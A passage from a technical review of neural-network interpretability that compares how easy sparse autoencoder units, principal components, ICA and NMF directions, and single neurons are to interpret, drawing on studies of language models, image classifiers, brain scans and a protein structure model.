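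The comparison favours PCA in one respect, because Bhalla and colleagues applied it to sentences that differed in a single known quantity, which therefore accounted for most of the variance. In a broad sample of text, the year might account for very little, and its shape could be spread over many components along with unrelated features. The autoencoders did not have this advantage, since they were trained on 500 million tokens of general text. PCA is a good way to examine a continuous quantity that a researcher already suspects, but this experiment does not show that it would find a quantity that nobody had suspected.

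One remedy for autoencoder units is to display several together. Bhalla and colleagues projected the activations onto the space spanned by the decoder directions of the top three units for the days of the week, and the loop reappeared. Finding such groups without knowing the concept is harder, because units that divide up a shape need not point in similar directions. Whether units tend to be active together or to exclude each other was a better guide than the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues used this to recover the groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

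### Showing the whole axis

If an axis represents a continuous quantity, the inputs between its poles can be as informative as those at the ends. For example, if a display shows only hot deserts at one pole and frozen lakes at the other, the axis could measure temperature or just separate deserts from lakes. Temperature becomes more plausible if the inputs in between range from warm beaches to cool forests.

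Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, made displays of this kind with synthetic images. A *tuning dimension*, a term from neuroscience, is a property of the input that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. The method has four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record a layer's activations at one random position in each.
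2. Use PCA or a related method to find a small number of axes.
3. Mark 32 evenly spaced points on each axis, from the lowest score in the data to the highest.
4. Convert each point back into a full set of activations, and optimise an image whose activations match it.

For PCA, the point with score *t* on an axis *w* is *x̄* + *tw*, where *x̄* is the layer's average activation vector. Dey and colleagues also tried spacing the points so that the same number of recorded activations lay between each neighboring pair. Most scores are close to zero, so this produced many similar images from the middle of the axis and few from the rest. The images were easier to read when the points were evenly spaced by score.

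A similar display can be made from real photographs by picking those whose scores are closest to the 32 points. This avoids synthesising images for points on an axis that may be far from any real input. In the plane of dogs, boats and clocks, the bottom end of the first component is (−1/2, 0), halfway between boats and clocks. No picture in the data lies there, so an image optimised for that point would not show what either group looks like.

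The synthetic images also don't show how far a point is from the origin, because Dey and colleagues matched activations by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) would therefore have the same best image, although their scores on the first component differ.

To check whether the method finds the right properties, they built a layer with known properties. It consisted of 28 *Gabor filters*, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges. Gabor filters resemble many first-layer filters in trained image networks, as well as the preferred stimuli that Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat's visual cortex. The 28 filters differed only in *frequency* (how fine the stripes are), *angle*, and *phase* (where the light and dark stripes fall).

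They compared PCA with three other methods, including *independent component analysis* (ICA). PCA makes the scores on different axes uncorrelated, while ICA tries to make them statistically independent, which is a stronger condition. ICA's axes also do not have to be perpendicular. With either three or six axes, ICA found frequency, angle and phase, while PCA found frequency and phase but not angle. The other two methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding, found none of the three.

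Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its axes must be perpendicular. Their results for a real network make this less convincing as a general explanation, because PCA found angle in both layers they tested but missed other properties. They applied PCA and ICA, with 16 axes each, to the first two layers of InceptionV1 and looked for seven properties that earlier research on its neurons had led them to expect. ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and frequency in the first.

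ICA is not a general solution either. In its standard form, it finds at most as many axes as there are neurons, so it could not give dogs, boats and clocks separate axes in a layer of two neurons. It also assumes that the underlying properties vary independently, which Barez and colleagues doubt is true of neural networks.

The evidence for ICA's advantage comes from Dey and colleagues' own reading of the images. They knew which properties they were looking for and decided by eye whether each one appeared. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and published the images so that others could judge. Interpreting one axis took about two minutes, and they did not go beyond the second layer. Deeper layers have at least 192 neurons each and respond to more complex patterns, and the researchers had no clear list of properties to expect there.

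## Are autoencoder units easier to interpret than principal components?

In most direct comparisons, sparse autoencoder units have been easier to interpret than principal components, often by a wide margin. But the first few principal components can be easy to interpret too, and ICA sometimes does as well as an autoencoder. The methods compared also tend to differ in more than their choice of axes, which makes it harder to tell what causes the gap.

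### 150 axes of each kind

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared autoencoder units with several alternatives in Pythia-70M, a very small language model with six layers. The researchers studied its *residual stream*, a list of 512 numbers per token that every layer reads and adds to. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 1,024 units. The alternatives were principal components, ICA axes, random directions, and the 512 coordinates of the residual stream, which are its closest equivalent to neurons.

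They computed simulation scores for 150 axes of each kind, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. For each axis, they gave GPT-4 five of the top 20 passages, then tested its explanation on five other top passages and five random ones.

In the early layers, autoencoder units scored far higher than any alternative, but the advantage shrank with depth. In the second-to-last layer, ICA scored about as high, and in the last layer the autoencoder was hardly better than the other methods. Scores also varied a lot between individual units. Among the first five in one dictionary, a unit for the number 5 scored 0.57 and a unit for words beginning with W scored 0.55, but one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

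Autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the score may underrate how interpretable the units there are. GPT-4 was given only the inputs, but units near the output are often easier to explain by what they make the model produce. One unit in the last layer, for example, raised the probability of various forms of closing bracket.

They also compared a unit that responded to apostrophes with a residual stream coordinate whose top inputs included many apostrophes. From their top inputs alone, both could look like apostrophe detectors. At lower activations, the unit responded mostly to apostrophes and other punctuation, while apostrophes accounted for very little of the coordinate's activity.

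### The effect of the threshold

An autoencoder unit filters out weak matches, which can come from interference between unrelated features. Its encoder adds a learned shift, always negative in practice, to each projection and sets negative results to zero. If the shift is −2, projections of 5, 1 and 0.5 become activations of 3, 0 and 0. A principal component has no such filter, so it is active on every input whose projection lies on one side of zero.

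The team tested whether this filter explained the difference. In preliminary work on a layer of 2,048 neurons, they gave neurons and random directions a similar negative shift, but this did not noticeably improve their results on the mixture of top and random passages. Autoencoder units without their shift still did better than neurons and random directions on that mixture, but became almost useless for predicting activations in random passages. For the 2023 paper, the team modified PCA and ICA so that only the *K* highest-scoring axes could be active on any token, where *K* was the average number of active units in an autoencoder of 512 units. This restriction accounted for only a small part of the autoencoder's lead.

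The control matches the number of axes active at once, but probably not how often each axis is active. Suppose scores on the first principal component are typically around 10 and scores on the hundredth around 1. The first component will be among the *K* highest on almost every token, and the hundredth on very few. Autoencoder units also differ in how often they are active, but nothing makes their frequencies match those of the components. The test therefore makes it unlikely that the filter explains most of the gap, but the filter could still have a larger effect on particular components.

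An average over 150 components also hides how much they differ. In the preliminary work, roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 components tended to be highly interpretable, while later ones were no more interpretable than neurons. The brain scans of primary visual cortex followed the same pattern. The researchers could interpret the poles of the first axes but no longer could by the 256th.

The choice of test passages can change which method scores higher. In the team's first attempt on the residual stream, autoencoder units scored no higher than single coordinates on the mixture of top and random passages, but higher on each kind of passage separately. Some coordinates were active throughout passages full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values" could separate those passages from random ones without predicting how active the coordinate was on individual tokens. Chen found the same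 problem in the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparison with random passages only. All the scores fell, but autoencoder units still came out ahead, especially in the early layers.

### Intruders among words

People did better on intruder tests with sparse axes of *word embeddings* well before anyone applied autoencoders to large language models. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The intruder test for an axis mixes its highest-scoring words with one that does not belong, and people try to pick that word out.

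Klindt and colleagues describe two such experiments. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues compared a non-negative sparse embedding with singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same axes as PCA if the data are centred. People found the intruder 92.33% of the time with the sparse axes and 46.33% of the time with 300 SVD axes. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues converted existing embeddings into sparse ones, which raised accuracy from 57% to 71%. Agreement between people also rose, from 70% to 77%.

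The 2012 result is one of the largest differences in favour of sparse axes, but the sparse method differed from SVD in two ways. It made most values zero, and it ruled out negative values, which left each axis with only one pole. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The 2015 improvement was smaller, but it was measured against the raw dimensions of an embedding, which are not principal components.

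### Concepts in brain scans

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (*BrainExplore*, 2025) ran a broader comparison on brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. They divided the visual cortex into regions and applied PCA, ICA, NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) and sparse autoencoders to the voxels, or small cubes of tissue, in each region. They used single voxels as a baseline. Because 10,000 photographs is not much data, they also used a network to predict brain responses to about 120,000 more.

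They had a vision-language model label which of about 1,300 visual concepts, such as "open mouth", each photograph showed. An axis's score for a concept was the share of the axis's top 0.2% of photographs that showed it, multiplied by up to two if the concept was rare. They counted a concept as found if at least one axis scored above 0.5 for it. To avoid rewarding chance matches, they paired axes with concepts using half of the photographs and calculated the final scores on the other half.

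The table gives the average number of concepts found per person.

| Axes | Measured responses only | With predicted responses | With predicted responses, score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 | 15 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 | 11 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 | 10 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 | 34 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 | 51 |

The autoencoders found more than twice as many concepts as PCA in every column. PCA found fewer concepts than single voxels did. The researchers entered each PCA and ICA component twice, once with each sign, so ignoring one of the poles cannot explain PCA's low counts.

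ICA found the fewest concepts with measured responses alone, but nearly matched the autoencoders with the extra data. Those autoencoder results came from several versions with different settings. When Wasserman and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all the data, ICA found 18.1% of the concepts, the autoencoder 15.7% and PCA 7.4%. The ranking of the methods was the same when they used only photographs with measured responses (10.4%, 5.6% and 1.8%), so the ranking does not depend on using predicted responses to choose the top photographs. The single autoencoder beat PCA in all 13 groups of regions they reported separately, and ICA beat the autoencoder in 12.

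PCA found few concepts that the autoencoders missed. Adding principal components to the autoencoder units did not increase the share of concepts found, whereas adding ICA axes increased it by 2.1 percentage points.

The autoencoders' main strength was that they produced more interpretable axes. Even after the researchers removed near-duplicates, about 9,000 autoencoder units across the brain had a score above 0.5 for some concept, compared with 226 ICA axes. But those units covered only slightly more concepts than the ICA axes did, so many of them must represent the same concepts, perhaps in different regions of the brain. This overlap could help a neuroscientist map where the brain represents food, but someone who wants a short list of what a region represents might prefer the ICA axes.

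A score above 0.5 is also a lenient standard. If a rare concept appears in 30% of an axis's top photographs, the adjustment can raise the score to 0.6, even though most of those photographs don't show the concept. The final score averages the scores for measured and predicted responses, so an axis that scores 0.2 on measured responses and 0.9 on predicted ones would also pass. The stricter threshold of 0.8 reduces both problems, and the autoencoders' lead over ICA was larger at that threshold.

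### More axes or sparser ones

Counting the concepts that match at least one axis favours methods with many axes. If each axis independently had a 0.1% chance of matching a given concept, at least one of 200 axes would match it 18% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 would match it 63% of the time. An autoencoder might therefore score higher than PCA only because it has more units.

Wasserman and colleagues varied the number of units and the strength of the sparsity penalty separately. The table gives the percentage of concepts that scored above 0.5. They measured these percentages on the photographs they used to choose among the models, so the percentages are higher than the final results.

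| Units per voxel | No sparsity penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, having eight times as many units added 6.1 points. Applying the penalty to the smallest autoencoder added 9.9 points, enough to beat the largest autoencoder without one. All these autoencoders set negative activations to zero, so rectification alone did not produce the benefit.

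The language model results support the same conclusion. Autoencoders with fewer units than the residual stream has dimensions reconstruct the activations less accurately than larger ones, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the smaller autoencoders' units scored about as well for interpretability.

The importance of sparsity may also explain why ICA does better than PCA. PCA ranks axes only by the variance of their scores, while ICA looks for axes whose scores do not follow a bell curve. Suppose the scores on axis A follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. On axis B, the score is 10 for the 1% of inputs that contain dogs and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.99. PCA would rank axis A slightly higher, even though axis B is the dog detector. ICA would choose axis B because its scores are far from a bell curve.

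In the language model, a direction's simulation score had almost no correlation with the variance of its activations (0.02). Its correlation with their skew, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, was 0.20. The skew correlation is weak, and it was measured on directions that autoencoders had learned, not on principal components. But it is consistent with ICA being the best of the alternatives in this study, and with a 2020 experiment by Dey and colleagues in which ICA recovered all the properties of a set of artificial filters and PCA missed one.

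### Principal components against neurons

In one comparison, principal components looked easier to interpret than neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each neuron and principal component, they displayed images for a series of points from one end of its range to the other. They showed 22 people two versions of each display, one in order and one shuffled, and asked which showed a coherent change from left to right. On average, people picked the ordered version more often for principal components than for neurons in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

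This is evidence that people can see a gradual change along the major principal components, but the task suits components better than neurons. In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 components account for 80% of the variance, as do the 2,782 most variable neurons. On average, each of those components therefore accounts for 1.9% of the variance and each of those neurons for about 0.03%, so the typical spread of scores is about eight times as large along a component as along a neuron. Points along a neuron's axis lie close together in activation space, so the images chosen for them may differ mostly in ways unrelated to the neuron.

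The task also favours units whose images change gradually, whether or not the units have a clear meaning. A neuron that is either off or strongly active for aeroplanes would be easy to label from its top inputs, but the images displayed for it might not change steadily. People may also see that a series of images changes smoothly without being able to name what changes.

The variance figures partly follow from the definition of PCA, because no other 42 perpendicular axes can account for more variance than the first 42 components. They are mainly useful for showing how concentrated the layer's activity is. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons, but most of the variation in their activity lies in about 1% as many dimensions.

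Dey and colleagues also removed the components or neurons with the highest variance and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This shows that the network relies on the high-variance components, which their variance alone could not establish. But removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer removes far more of its activity than removing 42 neurons. To test which axes matter more for a given amount of activity, one would compare removing the 42 components with removing the 2,782 neurons.

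These results may be consistent with the study of brain scans, in which principal components covered fewer concepts than single voxels did. Dey and colleagues compared the most important components with the most important neurons, whereas the brain-scan study counted the concepts covered by a whole set of axes. The first components could be easy to interpret even if the whole set covers few concepts.

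### NMF directions against neurons

The largest experiments with people compared neurons with NMF directions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used the forced-choice task with the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. NMF reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of directions whose entries and weights are never negative. Because no direction can cancel out another, each tends to capture a part of the pattern. The researchers chose NMF over a sparse autoencoder because NMF is more stable. Activations in these layers are also never negative, while an autoencoder can learn directions that no input could produce alone.

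They matched each of 80 neurons from each network to an NMF direction. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used NMF to break the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

Each participant did 40 trials in the standard layout, with either neurons or NMF directions. The strongly activating examples were nine chosen at random from the top 150, so they were somewhat more varied than the top nine.

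A participant can often solve such a trial by sorting images into categories. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its top images will show fish and its bottom images might show dogs. The participant can then pick the fish without noticing the scales. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images with the same category labels as the strongly activating ones. If they could not find enough, they used a broader category. This makes the weak images more like the matched negatives described earlier.

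The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Network | Categories matched | Neurons | NMF directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the quality checks. All three differences were statistically significant. Matching the categories widened the gap for ResNet50, so category sorting probably does not explain NMF's advantage. But after looking through the trials, they concluded that the control had only partly solved the problem.

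Some of the NMF directions' advantage may come from how they were found. Suppose the 300 images that most activate a neuron include 150 of cats, 80 of cars and 70 of lamps. NMF can separate the three groups, and keeping the most common direction selects the cats. This is a sensible way to find one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, but it leaves out the cars and lamps. Some of the test images may also have been among the 300 from which NMF learned the direction. Running PCA on the same 300 images and testing its strongest direction would have shown how much of the advantage was specific to NMF. Colin and colleagues recommend that future studies test directions learned from all of a layer's activations.

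NMF found fewer concepts than PCA in the brain scans and none of the three properties of the artificial filters. Its success with people therefore does not show that every method with non-negative or sparse units will do better than neurons, and the experiment did not test sparse autoencoders.

The NMF directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16), while the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant. In Pythia-70M, the autoencoder's advantage shrank with depth. The results may differ because deep layers of an image classifier respond to objects, which people recognise easily in photographs, while deep layers of a language model help predict the next token, which is harder to recognise from the input.

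The choice of axes also changed which network looked more interpretable. With NMF directions, people did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 (85.1% against 81.5%). With neurons, the two were practically tied. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each NMF direction *d* aligned with a single neuron. In a layer of *p* neurons, the score is

(√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1),

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖*d*‖₂ is its length. With four neurons, a direction along one of them scores 1, a direction spread equally over two scores 0.59, and one spread equally over all four scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

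Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition, but a rotation alone would also lower it. In the example from Shi and colleagues, two features rotated by 45° in a layer of two neurons would each score 0, even though the layer has no more features than neurons. Whatever the cause, the lower score helps to explain why judging ResNet50 by its neurons makes it look less interpretable than it is.

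### What a fair comparison would match

Nobody has yet compared PCA and sparse autoencoders while controlling for every relevant difference, such as the number of axes and how often each is active. Researchers also have to decide how to treat a component's second pole. In the language model study, a principal component counted as active on only one side. Since one pole may show only the absence of a feature, an interpretable component could get a low score just because of the arbitrary sign the software returned.

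Explained variance is harder to match because autoencoders use different units for different inputs. In the example with dogs, boats and clocks, only one rectified unit is active for each picture, but a researcher labeling every axis must examine three units instead of two principal components. A fair comparison should report both the number of active values per input and the total number of axes at the same reconstruction accuracy.

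The comparison also depends on which axes researchers score. Suppose people could interpret the first 42 principal components of AlexNet's first fully connected layer and none of the others. Only 1% of the components would be interpretable, but they would account for 80% of the variance. PCA would look useless if researchers averaged the scores of randomly chosen components, and perfect if they showed only the first ten. Weighting each score by the variance its axis accounts for would give a third result, so a study should report both weighted and unweighted averages.

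A fairer test on Pythia-70M's residual stream could split each of the 512 principal components at zero into a positive and a negative axis. This would include both poles and give 1,024 axes, rectified like the autoencoder's units and equal to them in number. Each axis would get its own threshold, so that it was active as often as an autoencoder unit paired with it. Researchers would still have to compare reconstruction errors, because cutting off weak scores removes some of the information in a component.

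Random directions should be tested the same way, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the inputs that most activate a random direction can also look meaningful. Simulation scores are a stricter test than looking at a few images. In the residual stream, single coordinates scored no higher than random directions, while autoencoder units in the early layers scored much higher than both. An untrained network would be another useful control, since autoencoders trained on one can also find units that respond to a single word.

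### Easy to label, complete or useful

Even a fair comparison of interpretability scores would not settle which axes to use. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* rotated a layer's axes, which made them harder to label but preserved all the layer's information. If *x* is the layer's original activations, *Q* is the rotation and *g* is the rest of the network, then the rotated activations are *r* = *Qx*, and *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) = *g*(*x*).

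Together, a layer's principal components reproduce its activations exactly, because they are just another rotation of the layer, but sparse autoencoders lose some information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Even if people could label every unit in that autoencoder, the labels would therefore leave out some information the model uses to predict the next token.

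More interpretable axes don't always give better predictions. The sparse word embedding of 2012 doubled people's accuracy at finding intruders, but Klindt and colleagues report that it predicted human behaviour and brain activity only about as well as SVD did.

Sparse axes can be more useful for changing a specific behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a larger model, Pythia-410M, with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The model should continue with "Bob", or with "Vanessa" if that name replaces "Bob" in the sentence. They tried to make the model respond to the original sentence as it would to the changed one, while altering as few units as possible.

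They ran both sentences and recorded the units' activations at one layer. Then they replaced the activations of selected units on the original sentence with those from the changed one:

*x′* = *x* + Σ (*c̄* − *c*)*f*.

Here *x* is the original residual stream at one token, *c* is a unit's activation on the original sentence, *c̄* is its activation on the changed sentence, and *f* is the unit's direction. The sum runs over the selected units. If a unit's activation goes from 1 to 4, for example, the edit adds 3*f*. The researchers used a search procedure to rank the units by their effect, and measured how close the model's predictions came to the target as the number of edited units increased.

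The edits needed fewer autoencoder units than principal components to get equally close to the target predictions, and the autoencoder edits changed the residual stream less overall. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. Editing every unit of a sparse autoencoder still did not reach the target predictions, and autoencoders with a stronger penalty ended further from them because their reconstructions were less accurate. Editing every principal component at every token would replace the activations completely and reproduce the target predictions.

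## What extreme inputs leave out

Better axes make top inputs easier to interpret, but these inputs are a tiny part of what activates a unit. They leave out the rest of the unit's activation range, other meanings whose inputs rank lower, and the unit's effect on the network's output. More varied data, matched negatives, or photographs in place of synthetic images would not fill these gaps alone.

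### The rest of the range

Suppose a unit has an activation of 9.5 on each of ten photographs of animal snouts, 4 on each of 1,000 photographs of wheels, and 0 on everything else. A display of the top nine images shows only snouts, so a viewer would call the unit a snout detector. But the snout activations add up to 95 and the wheel activations to 4,000, so wheels account for about 98% of the total.

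Whether "snout detector" is a mistake depends on how the next layer uses the unit, which the display doesn't show. If that layer multiplies the activation by a weight and adds the result to other inputs, each wheel has 42% as much effect as each snout, and there are 100 times as many wheels. But if the only neuron that takes the unit's activation as input subtracts 5 from it and sets negative results to zero, wheels have no effect and the label is right.

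Asking people whether a label fits the top inputs doesn't show whether it fits the other inputs that activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this test measures only *recall*, the share of activating inputs that have the labelled property. The label "snout" has perfect recall on the top nine images but only 1% over all 1,010 activating images.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much the top images matter in a real network by setting each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. They measured how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of error) on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They averaged the two changes for each photograph, added up the absolute values of these averages, and calculated what share came from the photographs that activated the channel most.

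| Photographs included | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 photographs contributed about 7.6 times as much to a channel's effect as an average one, but together they accounted for only 1.5% of that effect. One widely used method of describing neurons is based on only the top 15.

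The table probably overstates the importance of ordinary photographs. If a channel's activation is close to 2 on most of them, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on, which disturbs the output even where the channel carries no information about the picture. Setting each channel to its average would have been a better test. Adding up changes regardless of sign also lets small accidental changes accumulate over thousands of photographs. But even if the true effect of everything outside the top 100 were half what the table shows, the top 100 would account for only about 3% of the total.

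Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

*s(x)* = *w*₁*P*(*c*₁|*x*) + *w*₂*P*(*c*₂|*x*) + …

Here *P*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that image *x* shows concept *c*. For the invented unit, the best description would be 9.5 × snout + 4 × wheel. The method estimates the probabilities from labels or with SigLIP, then fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training images, not just the top ones. It keeps adding concepts, to a maximum of ten, until another one no longer improves the prediction enough.

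One neuron in ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods based on the images that activated it most identified only the snow. On new photographs, predictions from the linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of neurons in this part of the network, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

The explanations did much worse on a stricter test. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the network's loss. A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means it was no better than using the neuron's average activation. Linear explanations averaged 0.07, and the best earlier method averaged 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation, and they suggest applying their method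 to autoencoder units.

### Are weak activations noise?

Some researchers would ignore weak activations in a sparse autoencoder because many of them may be interference. Suppose two features have directions 80° apart, and a unit reads the second direction. When the first feature is present with strength 10 and the second is absent, the unit's input is still 10 × cos 80°, or about 1.7. Such interference is usually weak, so a strong activation is more likely to mean that the unit's own feature is present.

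Strong activations also tend to have larger effects. Bricken and colleagues argue this for their one-layer model, where a unit's effect on the scores for the next token is close to proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that their argument for deeper models is only heuristic. When they weighted the Arabic-script unit's activations by size, most of the total came from Arabic text. This supports the interpretation based on the unit's top inputs, but the total for the snout-and-wheel unit contradicts the interpretation based on that unit's top inputs.

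The argument against ignoring weak activations is that later layers still receive them. For example, a later unit might respond to enthusiastic writing about bridges by adding the activations of a tone unit and a bridge unit. When the tone is very enthusiastic, even a weak bridge activation could be enough to activate the later unit.

Displays that sample from a unit's whole activation range help to show what the extremes leave out. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range into 11 evenly spaced intervals. A team member who did not know which units were neurons then scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder units for interpretability. The median score for the autoencoder units' intervals was 12, and anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. Intervals of strong activation fitted the unit's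 overall interpretation better than weak ones. One possible reason is that an autoencoder's direction is at a slight angle to the feature it should match. If so, the poorer fit at weak activations is a reason to train a better autoencoder.

A unit's weak activations may also be related to its strong ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a unit that activated most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons and more weakly on passages about international conflict in general, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. "Nuclear weapons" is too narrow a label for this unit because the weaker activations reflect a related, broader topic rather than noise.

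Proteins allow a more exact test because a protein is a chain of amino acids whose identities are known. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structure. In each trial of their version of the intruder test, the four activating stretches of protein came from the same tenth of the unit's activation range. A language model found the intruder at least half the time for 17 of 141 units. The table compares two of these units at a high and a low threshold.

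| Measure | Glutamine unit | Leucine unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations above 60% of the maximum that were on the named amino acid | 65% | 100% |
| Share of that amino acid in the data with such an activation | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Activations above 15% of the maximum that were on the named amino acid | 8% | 67% |
| Share of that amino acid in the data with such an activation | about 50% | about 50% |

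Based on strong activations alone, each unit appears to respond mainly to one amino acid. When weaker activations are included, the leucine unit is still active mostly on leucine, but the glutamine unit is not very specific. Glutamine makes up about 4% of the data, so the figures imply that this unit exceeds the lower threshold at roughly a quarter of all positions.

Ten of the 17 units were like the glutamine unit, and their strong activations were especially informative. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model describe each unit, then checked the descriptions against databases of known protein structure and function. The databases supported the claims about context, such as zinc-binding sites, for nine of the ten glutamine-like units, but for only two of the six leucine-like units whose descriptions made a testable claim. The leucine unit's description placed it at the ends of helices,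 which the data did not support. Ignoring weak activations would therefore have worked well for the first group, but in the second it would have hidden a broad, graded response to one amino acid.

This is a small sample from one layer, and the language model seems to have relied mainly on amino-acid identity. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder slightly more often than the model did (36.3% against 34.3%).

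A test can also miss how a unit behaves at the weak end of its activation range. Jedryszek and Crook tested a rule that predicts a unit will activate at every occurrence of its preferred amino acid and nowhere else. For the ten units like the glutamine one, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.47 with the real activations on a mixture of top and random stretches, but only 0.08 on random stretches alone. The mixture contained too few places where the amino acid was present and the unit was inactive to expose the rule's errors.

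A simple compromise is to apply a label only to activations above a threshold. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) does this and describes a trade-off in which a higher threshold leaves fewer interpretable units but clearer ones. It also cautions that a single threshold may not suit every kind of dictionary. A threshold makes clear which activations the label covers, but it doesn't explain what the activations below it do.

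### Several meanings in one unit

The snout-and-wheel unit also has more than one meaning. No short description covers both snouts and wheels without also covering many images that leave the unit inactive. "Round things", for example, would include plates and clocks.

The oldest remedy is to group the activating inputs and display each group separately. To make synthetic images this way, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* groups the photographs that activate a unit, averages some from each group, and starts a separate optimisation from each average. This produced eight images of different kinds for a classifier's "grocery store" output, which should respond to both a shopfront and rows of vegetables. Ordinary activation maximisation may blend the types, as it did with the yellow dog and the bathtub. According to *Feature Visualization*, earlier researchers had clustered a network's activations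 over the training set and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the same idea to text. For each unit, it takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, uses a separate model to represent their meanings as lists of numbers, and sorts them into five groups with k-means. A language model then describes each group. The unit counts as monosemantic, or having one meaning, if the five descriptions are similar, and as having several meanings if they differ. OpenAI had called one neuron in GPT-2 XL possibly monosemantic, but its descriptions covered quantities, personal experiences, and words such as "a" before a noun.

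To check the descriptions, the researchers generated texts to match them and measured how often a matching text activated the neuron more than a control text did. For the best of each neuron's five descriptions, the matching text won 85% of the time, compared with 65% when the researchers shuffled descriptions between neurons. The average over all five was 65%, compared with 52% after shuffling, so many of the extra descriptions are weak. K-means always returns the number of groups the user sets, so five groups are not evidence of five meanings. Because the passages come from the top 1%, a meaning confined to weaker activations would still be missing.

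Another approach is to group inputs by *how* they activate the unit. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) take a unit's top inputs and calculate each previous-layer unit's contribution, its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. They scale these lists of contributions to the same length, so that only the pattern matters, and cluster them with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Then they split the unit into one subunit per cluster. Each weight goes to the subunit or subunits where its contribution is clearly largest, and if none is clearly largest, the subunits share it equally.

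Suppose the snout-and-wheel unit takes input from three earlier units, which detect noses, wheel rims and edges, each with a weight of 1. The edge unit contributes to both clusters, so each subunit gets half of its weight.

| Photograph | Noses | Rims | Edges | Original unit | Subunit 1 | Subunit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 7.5 | 0 | 2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

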